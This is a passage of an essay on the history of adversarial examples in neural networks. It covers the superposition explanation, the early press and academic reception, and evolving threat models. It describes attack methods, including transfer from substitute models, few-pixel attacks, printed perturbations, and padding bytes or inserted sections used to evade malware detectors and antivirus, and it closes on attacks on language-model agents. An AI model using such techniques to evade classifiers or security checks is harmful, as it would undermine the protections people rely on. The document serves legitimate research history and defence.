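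Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 100 features at right angles, plus one more that points equally between them. Its overlap with each of the others is 0.1. An ordinary image activates only a few features, so if two of them have a strength of 1, the extra feature has a measured strength of 0.2, which the network can learn to ignore. But an attacker can raise all 100 by 0.1. That change has a length of only 1, but it raises the extra feature's measured strength by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if the feature were fully present.

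*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are rarer in the data. Networks that stored more features were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one of the two attacks tested. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also caused them to store fewer features.

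Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a realistic network is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a trained ResNet-18, so they measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, which is consistent with those networks having less superposition. An attack with many gradient steps raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the account predicts, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

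*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) made more exact predictions. In its artificial task, the overlaps between features determine the best attack. Gradient descent found attacks that closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be the same direction). When the layer had room for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer depended on whether separately trained networks arranged their features alike. The transfer rate was 5 percent when the inputs were independent, which left the arrangement to chance, and 98 percent when correlations in the data made every network arrange its features the same way.

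Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have far more than ten dimensions in that layer, so overlap between classes probably explains little of their vulnerability to attack, unless strong weight decay reduces the number of dimensions the layer uses. Features in earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

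The superposition and fragile-feature explanations can both be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In its experiments, the features that robust networks dropped had overlapped more with other features than the ones they kept did.

### Whether people respond to the same patterns

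If perturbations contain real evidence for a class, people might respond to them slightly without noticing. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) described an experiment that tested this. Viewers saw two versions of an image that showed neither a cat nor a truck. One was perturbed to make computer vision models classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. The viewers had to say which version looked more like a cat.

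With a perturbation size of 2, presumably 2 steps out of 255, viewers' choices shifted by about 2 to 3 percent towards the models' answer. If that means percentage points above chance, viewers picked the "cat" version 52 or 53 times in 100. Larger perturbations had larger effects, though some of the increase could come from shapes that viewers could consciously see.

This effect is tiny compared with the networks' near-total failure, and it appeared only because viewers had to choose. Nobody mistook the image for a cat, but a pattern that meant nothing to people should have had no effect. The perturbations also came from an attack on several models at once, which favours whatever those models have in common. Nakkiran removed the common part, and it would be interesting to know whether his perturbations sway people too.

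The fixed-rule experiment makes it hard to maintain that networks learned nothing real, because a network can't get 43.7 percent of clean images right by learning from noise. But Goodfellow and colleagues made a more careful criticism in 2014, and much of it stands. They granted that the networks work on natural data but objected that they fail on other inputs. Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness on test images from the same source as the training images, so a pattern that came from how someone collected or compressed the photographs would count as useful, even if it had nothing to do with the objects in them.

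Not every adversarial example exploits a real pattern. Untrained networks have learned no patterns, yet their features are easy to manipulate, and Nakkiran's perturbations fooled a trained network without containing anything useful. But he had to add ten other networks to the search to remove the useful part. An ordinary attack on one network, which did not search for anything shared with other networks, produced the same wrong label in a new network 52.1 percent of the time under the maximum norm and 82.5 percent under L2.

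## Curiosity, flaw or security threat

Early readers of the 2013 paper disagreed about whether it described a scientific puzzle, a defect in deep learning or a way to attack machines. This disagreement was more basic than the argument over whether adversarial perturbations contain real features, which took shape only in 2019.

Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples as a puzzle in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The paper mentions no attacker, and it uses "adversarial" to describe the images, not a person who wants the network to fail. Its abstract puts adversarial examples second, after the finding about single units and random directions. In *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, an early 2015 article for the data science website KDnuggets, Zachary Lipton, then a PhD student, still called the finding about units the paper's main result.

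Szegedy and colleagues made their paper's wording more cautious before most people heard of it. They had posted a fourth version by 19 February 2014, two months after the first. In that version, the altered images are "hard to distinguish" from the originals, and the extreme rarity of adversarial examples is a "possible explanation" for why networks that generalize well still fail on them. Articles and comments from May and June quote firmer wording, apparently from an earlier draft, in which the images are "visually indistinguishable" and rarity is "the explanation".

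Some academics went on treating the result as a puzzle. In his reading-group slides of November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Shalizi speculated that the networks were doing exactly what their designers had asked. Training rewards correct answers on a finite set of images, with big gaps around each one, but does not constrain the networks' answers a short distance away. He described ten million training images as far fewer than the dimensions of the input space. They are in fact far more, since a colour frame of 200 by 200 pixels has only 120,000 values. The error does not undermine his argument, because in so many dimensions the images still leave nearly all of the space empty.

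### A flaw in every deep network

Adversarial examples reached a wider public in May 2014, five months after the paper appeared. A user called mikejuk posted *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* on the technology news site Slashdot, describing one of the findings as "frankly astonishing" and writing that every deep neural network has blind spots.

Szegedy and colleagues had claimed this only for the networks they studied. Extending the claim to every deep network was a fairly good guess, since researchers kept finding the same weakness in networks with ordinary training. The word "deep" was more misleading, because three of the six models in the main MNIST comparison had no hidden layers and also failed.

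The paper's wording made the mistake easy to make. Its stated main result was that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods does not hold for deep networks, which sounds like a contrast between deep learning and older techniques. But the researchers had not tested any kernel methods, and security researchers had already evaded one, the RBF support vector machine, in 2013.

mikejuk also asked what would happen if a self-driving car mistook a pedestrian for clear road, and whether human brains have similar errors built in. The post drew about 230 comments. Several people compared adversarial examples to optical illusions, or to glimpsing a paper bag and taking it for a dog. One thought the remedy was the same as well: a person looks again, and a car's camera delivers a slightly different frame milliseconds later, which the network will probably get right.

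Checking later frames should correct an error that is a rare accident, but it fails if the cause persists into the next frame. The 2013 experiments used only still images, so they don't show whether it does. Goodfellow reported in 2015 that averaging a network's answers over several glimpses of an image had not solved the problem.

Other commenters doubted that the car example was realistic. One had taken a programming course from Sebastian Thrun, a leader of Google's self-driving car project, and recalled that it involved no neural networks. As far as this commenter could tell, if the car's laser scanner detected something in the way, fixed rules made the car steer around it or brake. The objection concerned the cars of the time and would no longer apply once manufacturers used neural networks for more of the driving.

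One participant was not very surprised by the discovery that "non-linear classifiers behave non-linearly", and was almost relieved that someone had demonstrated what people in the field had long suspected. But nonlinearity can't fully explain the failures, because linear classifiers fail in the same way. The same participant asked how big the blind spots are and how densely they are packed, because a program could smooth over small, scattered ones. Researchers spent the next decade studying that question.

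Another commenter argued that adversarial examples merely showed that the networks weren't good enough yet, since they would be strange only in a dog classifier with a perfect test score. The MNIST results count against this, because both networks with hidden layers classified every training digit correctly, and the search still found a slightly altered, misclassified version of each digit it was run on.

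In June 2014 Ran Bi, a master's student in data science, wrote in KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* that all neural networks, possibly including the human brain, may have deep flaws. Bi misread the finding about units as showing that a network can still classify randomly distorted images. Bi also reported that mixing adversarial examples into the training set improves generalization, but did not mention that the gain in 2013 depended on perturbing the hidden layers or that Szegedy and colleagues called those experiments preliminary.

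Bi noted that adversarial examples are too rare to turn up in a test set, but objected that "rare" does not mean never, and asked readers to imagine such blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking systems. Somebody might want a classifier to fail in any of these settings, but Bi's worry, like the one about the pedestrian, was that it would fail by chance.

Of the possible dangers, the 2013 paper gives the least evidence for accidental failures. Random noise had little effect on networks that smaller, optimized changes fooled every time. Goodfellow agreed in 2015 that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. Yet the first public alarm was about accidents, although the experiments had shown a failure that practically requires a person or program to search for it.

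### A demand for proof

One of the first academic replies, *On the Claim for the Existence of "Adversarial Examples" in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (Neocleous and Schizas, 2014), questioned whether the problem was general but accepted that it would be serious if it were. Its examples again involve no attacker: a car that doesn't recognise a person in front of it, a misread cancer scan, a building wrongly identified as a terrorist target, and a prisoner whose execution depends on an IQ score that a network got wrong.

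They also feared that neural networks would be neglected again, as they had been for years after *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks. Many people blame the book for that neglect. After 2014, investment and research in deep learning instead grew enormously, and adversarial examples became one of the field's research topics.

But the two engineers considered the claim premature. Every network in the 2013 paper was feedforward, meaning that information passes through the layers once, from input to output. The brain is full of feedback loops, and nobody had yet looked for adversarial examples in artificial networks that have them. Their description of the evidence was fair, but it gave little reason to expect feedback to help.

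Neocleous and Schizas thought the matter would stay unsettled without a mathematical proof that blind spots exist in all network structures. Szegedy and colleagues had made no such universal claim, and taken literally it is false. A linear classifier can correctly classify Tanay and Griffin's 2016 images, in which one half is either black or white, without having any adversarial examples. That doesn't make networks used on photographs any safer. Their users need to know whether the networks people actually train have the weakness on the data they actually use, and experiments can answer that without a universal theorem.

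Finally, the engineers argued by analogy with human perception. People have blind spots too, such as the attentional blink, a brief lapse in noticing a second target soon after a first. But not everyone has the same ones, so the engineers reasoned that some networks might classify adversarial examples correctly, and the task would be to find those networks.

The 2013 tables already contained networks that could handle a fixed collection of adversarial examples, since some models correctly classified 98 percent of the digits made to fool another. This hardly helped, because a new search against those models found other digits that they got wrong. An example is adversarial for a particular model, so it is much easier to find a network that handles a fixed collection of them than one that has none of its own.

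Neocleous and Schizas also compared the effect to chaos, in which slightly different starting conditions lead to completely different outcomes. But almost any small disturbance grows in a chaotic system, while an image classifier reacts strongly only to small disturbances in a few directions. Nearly all others have little effect, which is why people had trusted image classifiers.

### Pictures of nothing

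In December 2014, Anh Nguyen and colleagues published *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which showed that networks could assign labels with almost complete confidence to pictures in which people see no object. Their best-known images look like television static or abstract patterns, and the networks gave them labels such as "lion".

Most of the pictures came from an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate images, keeps those the network classifies with the most confidence, alters them at random and repeats. According to Shalizi's notes, the team represented pictures in two ways. With the direct encoding, the algorithm changes the pixels themselves, and the results look like noise. With the indirect encoding, it changes a small program that draws the picture, and the results are more regular. The team also made some images by gradient ascent. The evolved pictures got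 familiar ImageNet labels with at least 99.6 percent confidence, and on MNIST the networks labeled pictures as digits with at least 99.9 percent confidence.

Shalizi compared the two papers, the first showing that changes people can't see can greatly alter a network's output, and the second that changes a person would find enormous can barely affect it. The set of images that a network puts in one class therefore has a very different shape from the set that a person would, even when the two agree on nearly all the test photographs. He thought that any method working with many features might have the same problem, and that this would be easy to test with an ordinary support vector machine.

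Adversarial examples and pictures of static are still different problems, because only an adversarial example has a correct label, which the network had found before the image was changed. A classifier trained on 1,000 categories has to divide its probability among them even when shown static. It could spread the probability evenly, but Andrej Karpathy explained in his blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* that the usual training objective doesn't require uncertainty about images unlike the training data. He also wrote that adding a "background" class and filling it with fooling images during training had not been an effective fix.

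Lipton found the second paper less surprising than the first. Recognisable pictures are a minuscule part of all possible pictures, so an optimizer that only has to avoid them can search almost the whole space. A linear classifier is also confident, without justification, in regions far from both its boundary and any data. This explains well why fooling images exist, but it doesn't justify the networks' confidence in them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' noise test from the same month, the maxout network mistook pure noise for digits far more often than the linear softmax classifier did.

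The press treated the two results as one story about machines that are easily fooled. Lipton complained that blog posts and a YouTube video had amplified the findings and occasionally distorted them. He attributed the backlash to the earlier enthusiasm, which had led readers to expect human-like understanding from image classifiers, so that they were shocked to find none.

### Whether deep learning was to blame

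Lipton's main reply was that nearly all machine learning methods fail when somebody chooses the input. In a logistic regression model with thousands of features, setting a single feature to an extreme value can flip the answer, and a person who looks at only a few features may never notice. In a decision tree, changing one yes-or-no feature can send an example down the wrong branch.

These examples fall short of the 2013 result, as he partly conceded. Pixels can't take extreme values, because they have to stay between black and white, and a viewer sees the whole picture at once. Goodfellow and colleagues had just given a better argument for the same conclusion. They argued that thousands of tiny changes can add up in a linear score.

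Karpathy built his reply on that argument. He wrote that the results were not a flaw in deep learning and not specific to images, and he fooled a linear ImageNet classifier to show this. He noted that computer vision researchers had seen similar trouble with HOG, an older hand-designed method that describes a picture by the directions of its edges. He also expected classifiers without usable gradients, such as random forests, to be vulnerable, because an attacker can estimate the effect of each change by trial and error. He had seen nobody confirm it, but Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow came close to confirming this in 2016, when they fooled a decision tree with examples made for logistic regression.

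Lipton's article had started a discussion in the comments with Goodfellow and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the site's editor asked Goodfellow to expand on his part. Goodfellow responded with a list of eight misconceptions. One was that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods. He answered that his team had found adversarial examples for every model it had tested.

The 2013 MNIST table supports this reply better than Karpathy's demonstration, which used a barely accurate classifier. The best softmax model in the table got most digits right, and fooling it took changes about as large as those needed to fool the two networks with hidden layers.

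That table gave readers in 2014 good reason not to call adversarial examples a flaw in "deep" networks specifically, but it did not rule out depth as a factor. The comparison covers only handwritten digits and very small networks. In 2013 no linear model could compete with AlexNet on photographs, so nobody could say whether a shallow classifier of similar accuracy would have been equally fragile on them.

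Deep networks may be easier to repair than linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a large enough network, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a robust function, and adversarial training made their maxout network much harder to fool. In his 2015 list, Goodfellow called deep learning with adversarial training the most resistant technique he had studied. Karpathy likewise saw "tangible hope for a solution" in deep learning's flexibility.

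Training may not find a robust function even if the network can represent one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir later proved, for simple networks, that gradient descent can settle on a fragile solution when a robust one exists. So the objection to deep learning as practised in 2014 had some merit if it was aimed at training rather than the number of layers. Ordinary training rewarded accuracy on clean images, and the networks achieved it.

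Goodfellow also rejected the idea that nobody knows whether human brains make the same mistakes. He reasoned that adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, so if brains shared the weakness, the altered images would look like optical illusions to people, and they don't. This argument is convincing for errors that brains would share with networks, but it can't rule out errors peculiar to brains, which nobody can search for by calculating the gradient of a person's answer with respect to each pixel.

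Shalizi had imagined a way to look for them. Some neurons in macaque monkeys respond selectively to faces, and one could evolve pictures to excite those neurons as strongly as possible, "if you could get the monkey to tolerate the apparatus for long enough". The shared part seems small, since the faintest perturbations barely shifted people's choices in the experiment Sohl-Dickstein described in 2023.

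### An attacker with a motive

Few people had yet described a deliberate attack on a deep learning system. Durusau (2014), *Intriguing properties of neural networks [Gaming Neural Networks]* hinted at one in the heading of a blog notice about the 2013 paper. Lipton considered the possibility directly in early 2015 and was doubtful, because optimizing an image requires access to the model. He wrote that a spammer can send test messages to see what Google's filter blocks, but is unlikely ever to get hold of the filter itself.

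Spam research had already shown that an attacker doesn't need access to a classifier's internals. Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on linear filters used only the filter's decisions on test messages, although it needed thousands of them. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) then reported that some adversarial examples also fooled models that hadn't been used to create them. Goodfellow argued that an attacker could therefore create the examples on a substitute model.

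In 2013, the smallest adversarial changes rarely fooled a second network trained on separate images, and larger ones fooled it at most half the time. Access to the target network therefore makes an attack much more reliable, as Lipton argued, but he was wrong to treat it as a requirement. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. Karpathy gave the example of someone who makes a fooling image at home and uploads it to get past a website's filter for racy pictures.

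Even so, when Goodfellow answered the claim that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice, he first said that training on them can improve accuracy on ordinary images, and only then raised security, with the example of the spammer. He also rejected the suggestion that a system could simply refuse to process suspicious inputs, because a spammer would still gain from messages that the filter declined to classify. He also thought that machines should classify adversarial images correctly because people do.

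Deep learning papers soon began to describe attackers explicitly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) classified attackers by their goals and their knowledge of the network. An attacker might want only to lower the classifier's confidence, or to make it mistake one particular class for another. The attacker might know the whole network, only some examples of its inputs and outputs, or something in between.

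Their own attack assumed full knowledge of the network and changed a few pixels a lot instead of changing all of them slightly. On MNIST it made the network output the chosen wrong digit 97 percent of the time while changing about 4 percent of the pixels, or roughly 32 out of 784. People still read the altered digits correctly. Unlike the attack in the 2013 paper, this one allowed visible changes, which brought it closer to what security researchers were already doing.

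All of these experiments fed pixel values directly into a classifier. A security camera or a car takes its own pictures, and an attacker usually can't edit the files. The changes that fooled AlexNet averaged less than two brightness steps out of 255, so one might have expected them to disappear when an altered image was printed and photographed.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints with a phone and gave those pictures to an ImageNet classifier. A large share still fooled it. Images from the one-step method survived this process better than those altered in many small steps, presumably because many-step attacks depend on finer patterns that the camera disturbs.

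This removed one reason to think the threat was imaginary. It also weakened the Slashdot suggestion that a new camera frame would fix the problem, since a photograph of a print is a new frame. But the researchers controlled the whole flat image that the camera saw. It is harder to fool a car with a real object as the distance and light change.

Other groups later tried such objects and other kinds of input. In an October 2025 lecture, Biggio showed some of the results, including 2016 attacks on face recognition and 2018 attacks on road-sign recognition. In a speech recognition example, the computer transcribes a recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" as a command to open a malicious website. Biggio's own group added a few padding bytes to malicious Windows programs and evaded a neural network that detects them. In 2021, he and his colleagues got past some commercial antivirus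 products by inserting harmless sections into malicious files, without access to the products' gradients.

### Doubts about the game

By 2018, papers about adversarial examples usually opened by presenting them as a security threat, and some researchers thought this claim went further than the facts supported. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues (2018) reviewed papers proposing defences and argued that most of them studied an abstract game unconnected to any specific security problem.

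In the standard setup, the attacker receives an image chosen by someone else and may change it only slightly. Real attackers seldom face such a restriction. A person who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A spammer can write a new message and doesn't care whether it resembles an earlier one. Defending against small changes doesn't stop these attacks, so a classifier can get better at resisting small changes without making its users safer.

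Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to describe what their attackers want, what they know and what limits them. Earlier work by Dalvi on spam and Biggio on malware had included such descriptions. Image researchers had instead taken their rule that changes must be small from Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper wasn't about attackers. Szegedy and colleagues kept the changes small because misclassification after a small change shows that the network isn't smooth. That is an excellent scientific reason for the rule, but it gives an attacker little reason to follow it.

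The criticism applies to some attacks more than others. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter, for example, needs people to still recognise it, which limits how much they can change it. But they can accept visible noise, a crop or a border, and will normally prefer whatever works most reliably.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow treated the small-perturbation game as a tool for basic research, not an applied security problem. The game is useful for research because a small enough change leaves the correct label as it was, so experimenters can score thousands of altered images without asking anyone to look at them. His view had changed since 2015, when he gave better accuracy as the first reason to study these images and security as the second. In the meantime, stronger adversarial training had tended to lower accuracy, which left security as the usual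 justification.

The 2013 paper's reputation changed in the same way. ICLR (2024) named it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award, which considered papers from 2013 and 2014. The winner was Diederik Kingma and Max Welling's paper on the variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. In its short citation, ICLR credited the 2013 paper with helping to start research on attacking neural networks and on training them to resist attacks. It did not mention the finding about units and random directions, which Lipton had taken to be the main result nine years earlier.

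Biggio told his audience in 2025 that adversarial attacks "seemed a toy/academic issue at the beginning". Language models have since given attackers more targets, he added, and companies are now deploying agents built on them. He still considered the classic image experiments toy problems and saw little progress on them after more than twenty years of work, though they have a clear mathematical formulation. He thought attacks on language models were more realistic, but nobody has defined precisely what it would mean for such a model to be secure, which makes the defences even harder to test.
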